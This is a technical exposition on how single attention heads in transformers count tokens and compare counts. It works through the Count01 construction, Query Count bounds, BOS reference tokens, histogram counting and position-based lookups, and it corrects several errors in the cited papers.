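A masked token has no weight, so it affects neither the decision nor the margin. But ordinary masks, such as the causal mask, depend on position and not on the symbol. The strict causal mask in *The Transformer Cookbook* also hides the query position, which would remove the equals sign from the average in Count01. Neither mask can hide 2s scattered among the 0s and 1s. Hiding them would require an additional mechanism that reads the symbols and builds a mask for each text.

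Rounding can have the same effect as such a mask. Yang and colleagues point out that in limited-precision arithmetic, softmax attention is identical to average-hard attention when the gap γ is large enough that e^{−γ} rounds to zero. In standard 16-bit floating point, a gap of 18 is enough.

### More token types than dimensions

So far each type could have any logit and any value, but in a transformer both are linear functions of the type's embedding. If the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are types, each type can have its own direction, and the designer can choose its logit and value freely. With fewer dimensions, choosing the logit and value for one type restricts the choices for others.

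Four types in two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose A is at (1, 1), B is at (−1, −1), and the irrelevant types C and D are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For any query, the logits of A and B have the same sum as those of C and D, so A and B cannot both have higher logits than C and D. C and D can still have neutral values, for example if the value is half the sum of the two coordinates, which is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C and D. If B and C trade places, a query along the first coordinate gives A and B higher logits than C and D. But any value that differs between A and B then differs by the same amount between D and C, so C and D cannot both be neutral.

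A head that always makes the same comparison can avoid such conflicts even with a huge vocabulary. It needs one direction in the embedding that separates relevant from irrelevant types and another that separates the two sides of the comparison. Similarly, Hayakawa and Sato's transformer recognises properly nested strings of k kinds of brackets with a width that grows only as log k, partly because all opening brackets can share one value.

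The difficulty is greater when the head must be able to count any type on request. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied this task in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* They called it Query Count, and it requires the model to report how often the last token of a text occurs in that text. M denotes the number of token types, d the embedding dimension and n the length of the text.

If d is at least M, a single head with uniform attention and a feed-forward layer of width d can solve the task perfectly. Each type has its own coordinate, so the average of the embeddings is a histogram of the text, and the feed-forward layer picks out the entry for the last token. When types share coordinates, their counts mix. Yehudai and colleagues show that if M is at least 2d, then for any choice of unit-length embeddings, two of the types have embeddings with a dot product of size at least 1/√(2d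 − 1). Each occurrence of one type then changes the apparent count of the other by that amount. With 100 types in 50 dimensions, the dot product for some pair is at least 0.1 in size, so 500 copies of one type distort the count of the other by at least 50. Their theorem gives an error of at least order √n, which corresponds to the case n = d. For a fixed dimension, the same calculation gives an error proportional to the length of the text.

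A second design, which they call CountAttend, uses low logits instead and works whenever d is greater than log M. The last token gives logit T to tokens of its own type and at most TJ to all others, where J is the largest dot product between two different unit-length embeddings. The gap is therefore at least T(1 − J). For the irrelevant tokens to weigh less than half a counted token together, it is enough that

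T ≥ ln(2n) / (1 − J).

This is the neglect condition with a limit of half a vote, and the factor 1 − J means that more overlap requires a larger T. For a text of 1,000 tokens, T must be 8.4 if J is 0.1, 15.2 if J is 0.5 and 76 if J is 0.9. Random embeddings with entries ±1/√d typically have a J of order √(log M / d), so J can be small even when d is far below M. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a recipe with explicit constants for such almost orthogonal vectors. To keep all overlaps below 1/4, the recipe uses 2,211 dimensions for 50,000 vectors, but for 1,000 vectors it would use 1,460, which is more than the 1,000 needed to give each vector its own dimension.

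CountAttend also requires a step that comparing counts would not. The head's output contains 1/c, where c is the count, and the feed-forward layer has to turn this into c. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a layer with one set of hidden units needs a width proportional to n to do so accurately enough.

They also prove a lower bound for transformers with any number of layers. For some text of N copies of one type followed by one more token, the error is at least

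N/2 − C / (M^{1/d} − 1),

where C depends on the size of the embeddings and value matrices, the steepness of the feed-forward layers, and the numbers of heads and layers. As the vocabulary grows at a fixed dimension, the second term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches N/2. The reason is that M points in a limited region of d-dimensional space include two that are close together, so the network receives nearly identical inputs whose correct counts differ by N. For realistic sizes, though, the bound is weak. With M = 50,000, d = 64 and N = 1000, it rules out perfect counting only if C is below about 92, a value that a network with several layers can easily exceed. The proof also treats attention as uniform on these texts, while a head with large enough logits can tell the last token from similar ones before it, as CountAttend does.

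For a related task, finding the count of the most frequent type, the limit on a single layer doesn't depend on the size of its weights. The product of the dimension, the number of heads and the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to M or n, whichever is smaller. The proof uses a text whose two halves each contain no repeats. The highest count is 2 if the halves share a type and 1 if they don't. To distinguish these cases, the attention layer must pass on enough information about the first half to check it against the second, but its output can hold only a limited number of bits. One head, an embedding dimension of M and a feed-forward layer with width of order M² are sufficient for this task.

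How much of this holds in trained models depends on text length and the type of attention. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to report the count of every token in texts of ten tokens, drawn from 32 types. Models with a BOS token came close to 100% accuracy whenever the dimension exceeded 32. With fewer dimensions, nearly orthogonal embeddings were often good enough, because counts are whole numbers and rounding removes small errors. Softmax and the BOS token made the models more robust to overlap. However, small overlaps have little chance to add up in texts of only ten tokens.

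Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on texts of 50 to 200 tokens, with 16 to 512 types and dimensions of 16, 32 and 64. The error rose as the vocabulary grew, and once the vocabulary was well above the dimension, the models did no better than guessing the average count n/M. Larger dimensions and more layers and heads delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Yehudai and colleagues describe a sharp transition at d = M, but they also report that performance fell steadily with vocabulary size, which looks more like a gradual loss. Each model trained for only 3,000 steps, so the experiments don't show how much longer training would help.

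They also tested four language models with two to four billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on lists of up to 30 numbers. Errors increased with the length of the list, and more steeply when the list contained more distinct numbers. Crowded embeddings are unlikely to explain these errors, because no list had more than eight distinct numbers and the models' embeddings have over 2,000 dimensions.

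## A complete head that compares 1s with 0s

Zsámboki and colleagues give a full set of weights for Count01. The model has one layer, one head and no feed-forward layer, and each embedding is a single number. It is small enough that a reader can calculate every output by hand and see exactly where its approximations fail.

### The weights and the logits

The query, key and value matrices are all equal to 1, so a token's embedding is also its query, its key and its value. The model has no positional encodings. It also has no layer normalisation, which usually rescales each embedding to a standard mean and spread, because it would make all one-number embeddings identical. The remaining choices are the embeddings, which depend on a large number N, and the output layer.

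The model decides between 4 and 5 at the equals sign. The query there is 1, so each token's logit equals its embedding.

| Token | Embedding, logit and value | Weight before normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | N | e^N |
| 1 | N + 1 | e^{N+1} |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| = | 1 | e |

The tokens 4 and 5 have the embedding N², which matters only after the model has written its answer.

### The output and its approximation

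Multiplying each weight by its value and dividing by the total weight gives the head's exact output at the equals sign:

y = (n_0 N e^N + n_1 (N+1) e^{N+1} + e) / (1 + n_2 + e + n_0 e^N + n_1 e^{N+1}).

The lone e in the numerator comes from the equals sign, which also attends to itself. BOS and the 2s have value 0, so they appear only in the denominator. If N is large, the terms with e^N dwarf the rest, and dividing through by e^N leaves the approximation that Zsámboki and colleagues use:

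y ≈ (n_0 N + n_1 e(N+1)) / (n_0 + n_1 e).

This is a weighted average of N and N + 1 in which each 1 counts e times as much as each 0. On a tie it equals the threshold given earlier, a = N + e/(1 + e), or about N + 0.731. The output rises towards N + 1 with more 1s and falls towards N with more 0s.

With N = 5, the threshold is 5.731. The text 10121= has three 1s, one 0 and one 2, and the approximation gives 5.891. The exact output is 5.872, which is also above the threshold, so the answer is 4. The text 0122= has one 1, one 0 and two 2s, so the 1s and 0s tie. The approximation gives exactly the threshold, but the exact output is 5.677, which is below it, so the answer is correctly 5.

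A skip connection adds the query token's embedding to the head's output y, so the output layer receives x = 1 + y at the equals sign. The layer computes a score for each possible next token, and the model outputs the token with the highest score. The scores are x − a − 1 for 4, a + 1 − x + ε for 5, and 4x − 12(N + 1) for the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, where ε is a small positive correction. At the equals sign, the first two scores simplify to y − a and a − y + ε. The EOS score is far below zero, and all other tokens score 0.

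The scores for 4 and 5 are so close to zero that the model works only if it always picks the token with the highest score. The score for 4 never exceeds 0.27, so if the model sampled its next token from a softmax over the scores, it would write 4 with a probability below 0.19, even in a text full of 1s. Multiplying the output layer by a large constant would fix this without changing which token scores highest.

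### How many 2s the head tolerates

The condition of Zsámboki and colleagues, n_2 ≪ e^N, requires n_2 to be much smaller than e^N but doesn't fix how much smaller. The weights determine the limit exactly. Set ε to 0 for now, subtract a from every value and multiply by the weight before normalisation. The contributions to the weighted sum are:

- e^{N+1}/(1 + e) for each 1, and the same amount with a minus sign for each 0
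- −a for each 2 and for BOS
- −e(a − 1) for the equals sign

The model therefore favours 4 exactly when

(n_1 − n_0) e^{N+1}/(1 + e) > a(1 + n_2 + e) − e.

This is the weighted vote that results from multiplying out the softmax denominator. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) applies the same step to a layer with any number of heads and no feed-forward layer, and proves that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits. So a single head, which can compare two counts of any size, can't tell whether exactly one of two bits is 1.

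The rule gives the largest number of 2s at which the head still detects a lead of one. The last column of the table is for a head with the same logits as the original, but with value 1 for the 1s, value 0 for every other token, and a threshold of 0.731.

| N | e^N | Most 2s, original head | Most 2s with values 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 15 | 144 |
| 6 | 403 | 40 | 399 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 100 | 1,092 |
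| 8 | 2,981 | 246 | 2,977 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 1,497 | 22,022 |

Suppose N = 5 and the input has three 1s and two 0s. With fifteen 2s the output is 5.7336, just above the threshold of 5.7311, and with sixteen it is 5.7299, just below. Although thirty 2s are only a fifth of e^5, they are twice as many as the head can handle when the 1s lead by one.

The original head tolerates far fewer 2s than e^N because its keys and values are the same number. N is meant to give the 1s and 0s higher logits, but raising it also raises their values, and the threshold with them. The 2s stay at value 0, so their distance from the threshold grows to N + 0.731, while a 1 remains only 0.269 away from it. By the general neglect condition, which takes both distances into account, this divides the tolerable number of 2s by about 1 + 1.37N. The exponential grows faster than this divisor, but for N = 8 the divisor is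 12. With values of 1 and 0, the limit would be e^N − 1 − e, so the condition of Zsámboki and colleagues would be almost exact without the word "much".

BOS and the equals sign also use up part of the tolerance. They use up 0.17 votes at N = 5 and 0.76 votes at N = 3, where a single 2 is then enough to hide a lead of one. At N = 2, the head misses a lead of one even without any 2s.

The number of 2s the head can handle grows in proportion to the lead, so a head with a small N can still be accurate on typical texts. If the three counts in the Count01 test texts are independent and uniformly distributed over the ranges given earlier, the hand-built head answers correctly on about 91% of texts for N = 5, 96% for N = 6 and 99% for N = 7. The smallest whole-number N that makes it correct on every text is 8.

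### Errors favour 5, and so does the correction

BOS, the 2s and the equals sign all have values below the threshold, so they all push towards 5. The head can therefore wrongly write 5 when the 1s lead narrowly, but it never writes 4 when the 0s lead or the counts are equal. On a tie, the approximation would give 4 and 5 equal scores, and the small push from the other tokens makes the head write 5, which is correct. The push also gives the right answer when a text contains no 0s or 1s, a case that Zsámboki and colleagues exclude.

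The correction ε is meant to compensate for the approximation error, but it raises the score of 5, which the error already favours. The model now writes 4 only if y exceeds a + ε/2, so a positive ε makes the head miss more leads.

It also sets a limit on the length of the text. Without any leaked weight, a lead of one puts the output above the threshold by

0.731 / (n_0 + e(n_0 + 1)),

which is about 0.197/n_0 for long texts. The formula of Zhu and Chiang for the room between the two closest outputs leads to the same figure. At a logit difference of 1, the room is about 0.79/n, and half of that is 0.197/n_0 when n is about 2n_0. Since this margin shrinks as the text grows, any fixed ε eventually exceeds it. With ε = 0.01, the head misses leads of one from 39 zeros onwards, even if there are no 2s and N is enormous. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 392 zeros.

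The limit on ε is stricter when the text contains 2s. For N = 8 and a text with 200 ones, 199 zeros and 200 twos, the margin is 0.00018, so ε must stay below 0.00036.

A negative ε would act in the right direction but fail on ties, because the output for a tie approaches a from below as the text grows and eventually exceeds any fixed threshold below a. The 2s act like a number of votes, while ε shifts the output by a fixed amount, which corresponds to more votes in a longer text, so no fixed ε can cancel the leak at all lengths. In exact arithmetic the best choice is ε = 0. A tiny positive value could be useful only if rounding erased the weight of BOS and the other tokens, leaving nothing to break ties.

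A correction through BOS works better because BOS adds the same number of votes at every length. For N = 5, changing its embedding from 0 to 5.77 almost cancels the push from the equals sign and raises the limit from fifteen 2s to eighteen. The correction can't raise the limit much further, because if BOS added enough votes to offset several 2s, it would turn ties into majorities in texts without 2s.

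### Ending the text

After the model writes 4 or 5, that token becomes the query position, and the model must write EOS next. The token's embedding is N² for this reason. The query N² multiplies every key, so the logits are 0 for BOS and the 2s, N² for the equals sign, N³ for the 0s, N³ + N² for the 1s, and N⁴ for the answer token itself.

With N = 5, the answer token has logit 625 and each 1 has logit 150. The weight of a 1 is e^{−475} times that of the answer token, which is negligible for any text that could exist. The head returns almost exactly the answer token's value, N² = 25, so the counts no longer affect its output.

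The skip connection adds another 25, so the output layer receives x = 50. The score is 43.3 for 4, about −43.3 for 5, and 4 · 50 − 12 · 6 = 128 for EOS, so the model ends the text. As x increases, the EOS score rises four times as fast as the score for 4, but it starts much lower, so EOS has the highest score only when x is large. At the equals sign, x is at most N + 2, which is too small. If N is a whole number, it must be at least 3 for EOS to have the highest score after the answer.

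One head can do both jobs because its query differs between the two tokens. The query is 1 at the equals sign, which is small enough to spread attention over all the 0s and 1s, and N² at the answer token, which is large enough to concentrate attention on a single position.

### Reversed answers in the paper and the thesis

The weights solve the task as Zsámboki and colleagues define it, where the answer is 4 if there are more 1s than 0s. Parts of the paper's text are inconsistent with the weights. The appendix introduces the threshold with the statement that y ≥ a exactly when n_0 ≥ n_1. The inequality between the counts should be n_1 ≥ n_0, because the output rises with the number of 1s. The informal description in the main part of the paper swaps the answers, giving 5 if there are more 1s and 4 otherwise.

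Two smaller errors don't affect the construction. The printed output layer has nine entries for eight tokens, one zero too many. The scores after the answer token leave out the skip connection's contribution, so at N = 5 they are 28 for EOS and 18.3 for 4 instead of 128 and 43.3, though EOS scores highest either way.

The same head appears in an earlier master's thesis by one of the paper's authors, *Solving Mathematical Problems with Transformers* (Fraknói, 2024). Fraknói calls it a minimal theoretical transformer for the "noisy majority problem" and lists it among the thesis's own contributions. Its embeddings, matrices and threshold are identical to those in the paper, but its output layer has no ε. The exact rule therefore applies to the thesis version without adjustment, and the limits of 15, 100 and 246 2s for N = 5, 7 and 8 are correct for it.

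The thesis, however, defines the task the other way round, with 4 as the correct output if n_0 ≥ n_1 and 5 if the 1s lead. The weights are wrong on almost every text for this task, because they produce 4 when the 1s lead and 5 when the 0s lead or the counts are equal. The only exceptions are texts where the 1s lead narrowly but the 2s cause the head to output 5, which is correct by accident. Swapping the output weights and biases of 4 and 5 fixes the head, including on ties.

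### A redesign with neutral values

Zsámboki and colleagues write that the equals sign has to attend to 0s and 1s "with different but large weights". This is unavoidable in their attention head because a 0 and a 1 need different values, and with K = Q = V = 1 and a query of 1, different values give different logits. But if the equals sign has embedding 0, its query is 0, so all logits are 0 regardless of the other embeddings. Attention is then uniform, and the 2s can have a neutral value instead of a low logit.

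This only requires new embeddings. The three matrices stay equal to 1.

| Token | Original embedding | New embedding |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | N | −1 |
| 1 | N + 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| = | 1 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | N² | 6 |

The head's output at the equals sign is now

y = (n_1 − n_0 − 0.5) / (n_0 + n_1 + n_2 + 2).

The threshold is 0. Since the counts are whole numbers, y is positive exactly when there are more 1s than 0s, for any number of 2s and any length. For 10121=, y is 1.5/7, or about 0.214, so the answer is 4. For 0122=, y is −0.5/6, or about −0.083, so the answer is 5.

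The values +1 and −1 come from the MAJORITY head in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*. BOS breaks ties by contributing minus half a vote. In the constructions of *Counting Like Transformers*, BOS instead adds nothing to a count but increases the denominator by one, and a feed-forward layer then compares the counts. The redesigned head does the whole comparison within the average, so it needs no feed-forward layer.

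The output layer is also simpler. Its scores are x for 4, −x for 5 and 4x − 12 for EOS, with no ε. At the equals sign, the skip connection adds 0, so x = y lies between −1 and 1 and EOS scores less than −8. After the answer, the query is 6 and the answer token's own logit is 36, compared with 6 for a 1. The head returns almost exactly 6 and the skip connection adds another 6, so the scores are 36 for EOS and 12 for 4. EOS wins whenever x is above 4, and x is always above 5 here because the head's output can't fall to −1, the smallest value in the text. EOS therefore wins after the answer at every length. Without the skip connection, it would still win for texts of trillions of tokens.

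The redesign removes N, the approximation and the limit on the number of 2s, but the 2s now reduce the margin directly. In a text with 100 ones, 99 zeros and 200 2s, the output is 0.5/401, or about 0.0012. The values of 0s and 1s are now 2 apart instead of 1, so the margin is 0.0006 on the original scale. The original head's margin is smaller for N = 8, at 0.0004, but larger for N = 12, at 0.0019, because the higher logits give the 2s almost no weight.

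Small errors in a neutral value add up. If each 2 has a value of 0.003 instead of 0, 200 of them turn a tie into a majority. The embedding of the equals sign must be precise too. If it is 0.002 instead of 0, the query gives the 1s slightly more weight than the 0s, and a tie of 200 against 200 also comes out as a majority. A solution that must be this precise may be hard to reach by training. None of the 650 heads that Zsámboki and colleagues trained with one-number embeddings separated the test texts perfectly.

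## Comparing a count with a fixed number

Repeating a text leaves its average unchanged, so the average alone does not determine whether the text has at least k tokens of type A. To make that comparison, a head must measure n_A against a quantity that does not depend on the text's length. The BOS token provides this quantity because every text has exactly one.

### BOS as the reference

Give BOS the value 0 and each A the value 1, and suppose for now that the text contains nothing else. If s_A − s_BOS = −ln k, then BOS weighs as much as k As, and the head returns

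y = n_A e^{s_A} / (n_A e^{s_A} + e^{s_BOS}) = n_A / (n_A + k).

The output rises with every additional A and reaches 0.5 when there are exactly k of them.

| | k − 1 As | k As | k + 1 As |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| k = 100 | 0.4975 | 0.5000 | 0.5025 |

When the number of A's, n, is near k, one extra A raises the output by about 1/(4k), the slope of n/(n + k) at n = k. The increase is about 0.05 for k = 5 and 0.0025 for k = 100.

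With θ = 0.5, a text with exactly k As falls on the threshold and is classified as "no". A test for "at least k" should switch from "no" to "yes" halfway between k − 1 and k, so BOS should weigh as much as k − ½ As. For k = 5, the logit difference is then −ln 4.5, or about −1.50, and the head returns 0.471 for four As and 0.526 for five.

This choice also leaves nearly as much room for error in the threshold as possible. If BOS weighs as much as c As, the outputs for k − 1 and k As differ by c/((k + c)(k − 1 + c)). This difference is largest at c = √(k(k − 1)), which is 4.47 for k = 5. Equal logits, the best choice for MAJORITY, work poorly here because they correspond to c = 1 and give a difference of 1/(k(k + 1)), which is only about 0.0001 for k = 100.

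In MAJORITY, the range in which the threshold can lie narrows as the text gets longer. When a count is compared with a fixed number k, the width of this range depends only on k, provided that the text contains only BOS and As. A single head can also be used with several thresholds, because its output always increases with n_A. For example, if BOS gets seven times the attention weight of an A, the text has between five and ten As exactly when the output lies between 0.391 and 0.6, and a feed-forward layer can check both limits.

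Other tokens can replace BOS if they appear a fixed number of times, like the equals sign in Count01. Yehudai and colleagues point out that a positional encoding that marks only the last position is enough. Yang and colleagues show in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that an encoding that alternates between +1 and −1 also works under a causal mask. The average of these values up to the current position is 1 at the first position and at most 1/3 at every later one, so a feed-forward layer can identify the first token, which can then serve as the reference.

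### Irrelevant tokens raise the threshold

Now add n_irr irrelevant tokens with value 0, whose logit lies γ below that of A. Together they weigh as much as n_irr e^{−γ} As, and this weight adds to that of BOS. The head therefore answers yes only if

n_A > k − ½ + n_irr e^{−γ}.

For k = 5, a gap of 5 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the right-hand side is 11.2, so the head's threshold is twelve As instead of five.

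The head accepts a text with exactly k As only if the irrelevant tokens together weigh less than half an A. This requires γ > ln(2n_irr), or 7.6 for 1,000 tokens. Since BOS lies ln(k − ½) above A, the irrelevant logits must lie more than

ln(n_irr (2k − 1))

below that of BOS. For 1,000 irrelevant tokens, this is 9.1 for k = 5 and 12.2 for k = 100. With k = 5 and five As, the head returns 0.497 when the irrelevant tokens lie 9.0 below BOS, and 0.502 when they lie 9.2 below.

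A head that compares two counts needs a gap of only 6.9 for the same 1,000 tokens, because they can shift the comparison by almost a whole vote before a lead of one is lost, and no token has to outweigh the counted ones. When comparing a count with a fixed number k, the designer can recover most of the missing half vote by setting the switch point just above k − 1, since irrelevant tokens with value 0 can only raise it. But a text with k − 1 As and no irrelevant tokens is then barely below the switch point.

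A neutral value removes the problem. If A has value +1, BOS has value −1, all other tokens have value 0 and θ = 0, the output is

y = (n_A − k + ½) / (n_A + k − ½ + n_irr e^{−γ}).

As in the comparison of two counts, irrelevant tokens then affect only the margin. For k = 5 and five As, the margin is 0.053 without irrelevant tokens. Adding 1,000 irrelevant tokens reduces it to 0.031 if their logits are 5 below A's, and to 0.0005 if their logits equal A's.

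*Counting Like Transformers* uses uniform attention to compare a count, n_A, with a fixed number, k. At position i, the attention layer returns n_A/(i + 1) and 1/(i + 1), the second of which comes from the BOS token. A feed-forward layer multiplies the second value by k and compares the product with the first, so the same two values work for every k. Counts that differ by one produce attention outputs only 1/(i + 1) apart, which is about 0.001 after 1,000 tokens.

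### References that change with the text

Trained models can learn their own reference, and it may be a bad one. Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Counting*, trained small transformers on strings of 512 symbols, made up of 0s, 1s and square brackets that marked off four regions. The model had to count the 1s in each region. It had an encoder and a decoder, each with one attention head.

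The best model had a BOS token, a causal mask and no positional encoding. In its encoder, each 1 attended only to the brackets before it, which tagged it with its region. The decoder's head then attended to the 1s in the requested region and to BOS. Without BOS, the head would have returned the same average for any number of 1s. The model's predictions became less sharp as the count grew. One reason is that neighbouring values of n/(n + c) get closer together with every additional 1.

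Golkar and colleagues also examined models that were accurate on the training distribution but failed elsewhere. The most accurate model without a positional encoding or BOS token used the closing brackets as its reference, and there were always four of these in training. The model still worked on strings of 300 symbols, but its accuracy dropped to chance when there were three regions instead of four. Another model used the 0s, whose number is about half the length of the string. It worked with three regions but failed on the shorter strings.

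The same formula accounts for both failures. If there are r reference tokens and each weighs as much as c 1s, the head returns n/(n + rc), which depends only on the ratio n/r. Three 1s and three brackets therefore give the same output as four 1s and four brackets. A string of 300 symbols has about 146 zeros instead of 252, so every count appears about 1.7 times as large as it is. Even at the training length, the number of 0s is an imprecise reference because it varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11.

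### Counting every token in a text

In the histogram task, a model outputs, for each token in a text, how many times that token appears in the text. For A, B, D, D, B, B, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. Behrens and colleagues identified two ways a one-layer transformer can do this.

In relation-based counting, attention compares each token with all the others and gives matching tokens a different logit from the rest. The head's output then encodes the count along a single direction, so the feed-forward layer needs only one hidden unit to read it.

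In inventory-based counting, attention only averages the token embeddings, and the feed-forward layer has one hidden unit for each type. The skip connection adds the token's own embedding to the average, which lifts the unit for that type above zero while all the others stay off. The value of the active unit gives the share of that type in the text. This share is easy to turn into a count in these experiments because every text has the same length, ten tokens in the main experiments.

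Under softmax, relation-based counting depends on BOS. The construction of Behrens and colleagues gives the types orthogonal embeddings of length one and sets the embedding of BOS to their sum. A token then gives logit 1 to BOS and to tokens of its own type, and logit 0 to all others. If its type occurs c times among L tokens, the weight of BOS is

e / ((c + 1)e + L − c).

For L = 10, the attention weight is 0.188 for a count of one, 0.168 for two, and 0.091 for ten. The hidden unit takes this weight as input. The other tokens also affect the weight because their logits are only 1 lower, but when L is fixed, each count still gives a different weight.

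Without BOS, the softmax weights of the ordinary tokens add up to 1 whatever the counts are. A direction that all tokens share then carries no information, so the model has to use an inventory instead. If the model doesn't use softmax, it adds the scores instead of averaging them, and one hidden unit is enough even without BOS.

Behrens and colleagues trained models with 14 embedding dimensions and 14 hidden widths, from 1 to 128, five times each. The table lists one accurate softmax model of each kind for 32 types and texts of ten tokens.

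| Attention | Strategy | Hidden units in the construction | Accuracy of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the tokens, with BOS | relation-based | 1 | 99.9% (dimension 45, 2 hidden units) |
| Depends on the tokens, no BOS | inventory-based | 32 | 99.5% (dimension 32, 32 hidden units) |
| Same weights for every text, no BOS | inventory-based | 32 | 100% (dimension 64, 64 hidden units) |

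When attention depended on the tokens but there was no BOS, softmax models came close to 100% accuracy only when the dimension and the hidden width were both about 32 or more. Models without softmax did about as well as those with BOS when the dimension was at least 32, even with a single hidden unit. Adding a second layer changed little. On texts of 30 tokens, accuracy was much lower for the same amount of training, although the constructions still apply at that length. Behrens and colleagues suspect that the larger number of possible inputs makes training harder.

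The trained models differ from the constructions. In the 99.9% model, tokens gave less weight to matching tokens than to different ones, the reverse of the hand-built version. The weight of BOS should then rise with the count instead of falling, which is just as useful for determining the count. To test whether the feed-forward layer relied on this weight, Behrens and colleagues fed it artificial mixtures of embeddings. Its prediction depended on the share of BOS in the mixture but not on which other tokens the mixture contained.

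When there are fewer embedding dimensions than token types, softmax can suppress the overlap between embeddings if the temperature is low enough. Behrens and colleagues give a formula of ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ + 2 dimensions for T types, which comes to 8 for 32 types, although their paper states 7. Their construction with one hidden unit and no softmax has a bound of 30 dimensions.

All these models output one of ten possible counts, and the output layer computes a separate score for each. Each score is a linear function of the hidden unit's value, and the slopes and offsets can be set so that a different score is highest for each count. The output layer thus turns the BOS weight into a count, but it needs one output for every possible answer.

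### Looking up the count by position

A network that uses the count as a number in a later calculation has to get it another way. Yang and colleagues use a second attention layer that treats the positions of the text as a ruler. The network takes three steps to check whether c, the number of As up to position i, is at least k.

1. Average. A uniform head returns c/i, the share of As so far.
2. Look up. The next layer forms a query from c/i and 1/i, and a key from 2j and −j² for every position j. Their dot product is (2cj − j²)/i. Since 2cj − j² = c² − (j − c)², it is highest at position j = c. The value of each position is its own number j, so the head returns approximately c.
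3. Compare. A feed-forward layer subtracts k − 1 and rounds the result to 0 or 1.

In the second step, attention must peak sharply at position c, but the dot products at c and its neighbours differ by only 1/i. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply the query by 3 and use a temperature of 1/n, where n is the length of the text. The logit at position j is then γ(2cj − j²), with γ at least 3. The head's output differs from c by at most (3/2)e^{−γ}, which is about 0.075 when γ = 3.

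Suppose a text of 20 tokens contains five As and the query is at the last position. The average is 0.25, and the lookup gives the following weights.

| Position j | Logit before dividing by τ | Logit after dividing by τ = 1/20 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.15 | 63 | 0.000006 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 72 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 75 | 0.909 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 72 | 0.045 |
| 7 | 3.15 | 63 | 0.000006 |

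The errors on the two sides cancel, so the head returns almost exactly 5, but they can't cancel at the edge of the text. With only one A, the head returns 1.047, which is still well within the bound. At a temperature of 1, it would return about 2.2.

A count of zero needs separate handling because there is no position 0. If the token at query position i is an A, the count c is at least one, so position c exists. Otherwise c is smaller than i, so position c + 1 exists, and the network can look up c + 1 and subtract one.

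The same method works for sums of several counts with whole-number coefficients. If Λ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplying the query by 3Λ instead of 3 keeps the error in each count below 1/(4Λ), so the error in the sum stays below 1/4. The values for yes and no differ by 1, so rounding removes the error.

This construction works even when there are irrelevant tokens, because they have value 0 in the first step and the 1/i in the query accounts for their effect on the denominator. But the average must be very accurate, because an error of δ moves the peak by iδ positions. After 1,000 tokens, an error of 0.0005 puts the peak halfway between two counts.

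The construction also requires unusual position embeddings. To count tokens up to the query position, they must contain 1/i, i and i². Counting tokens after that position also requires 1/(n − i + 1). In a text of 1,000 tokens, i² reaches a million. Keeping the temperature at 1 adds the entries i·n and i²·n, and i²·n reaches a billion in the same text. With a causal mask, a temperature of 1/i works and the construction doesn't require n in advance.

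In return, the lookup can test any property of a single count. If position j has value 1 when j is at least k and 0 otherwise, the head directly outputs approximately 1 when the count is at least k and approximately 0 otherwise. The error is at most 4e^{−γ}, or about 0.2 for γ = 3. If odd positions have value 1 and even positions have value 0, the same head solves PARITY.

### Inverting one over the count

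In the CountAttend design of Yehudai and colleagues, if the last token's type occurs c times in the input, a single attention layer gives each occurrence a weight close to 1/c. An extra coordinate is 1 for the last token and 0 for all others, so the head's output in that coordinate is also close to 1/c. The feed-forward layer then has to convert this value into c.

Yehudai and colleagues do this with four hidden units for each possible count k. Together, the four units output k if the input lies between 1/(k + ½) and 1/(k − ½), and 0 otherwise. Adding up these outputs for all counts from 1 to n takes 4n hidden units, or 4,000 for texts of up to 1,000 tokens.

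Their lower bound, a width proportional to n, is too strong. A layer with one set of hidden units computes a piecewise linear function, and they argue that this function must bend between 1/k and 1/(k − 3) for every k. The inequality behind this step fails for every k ≥ 4. For example, the straight line exact for the counts 97 and 100 is off by only 0.02 for 98 and 99.

A line that is exact for two counts a and b overshoots the counts between them by at most (√b − √a)². Lowering the line by half that amount keeps every error below ½ as long as √b − √a is less than 1. One linear piece can therefore cover all counts from 100 to 120, and roughly √n pieces cover the counts from 1 to n, so a width of a few dozen is enough for 1,000 tokens. A layer of fixed width still fails on long enough texts, but these are much longer than the published bound implies.

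The inversion also requires precise attention weights. The weights for counts of 999 and 1,000 differ by only a millionth, so the feed-forward layer needs a slope of about a million to separate them. The lookup avoids the growing width, but its position embeddings contain equally large numbers.

The network can decide whether c is at least k without the inversion, by checking whether the weight is below a threshold between 1/k and 1/(k − 1). For k = 5 these two weights are 0.05 apart, almost as far apart as the two outputs of the head with a heavy BOS token. For k = 100 the weights are 0.0001 apart, while that head's outputs are 0.0025 apart.

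## What changes as the input gets longer

As a text gets longer, irrelevant tokens gain total weight because there are more of them, and each counted token has less effect on an attention head's output because the head averages over more tokens. Wider logit gaps can limit the total weight of irrelevant tokens, but they can't restore the effect of one token in an average over thousands.

The table below shows both effects. In the second and third columns, the relevant tokens have logits 5 higher than all other tokens. The last column is for a uniform head that gives 1s the value 1 and all other tokens the value 0.

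| Tokens in the text | Weight of a single relevant token | Total weight of a type that makes up 10% of the text | Change in output when one 0 becomes a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 94% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 94% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 94% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 94% | 0.000001 |

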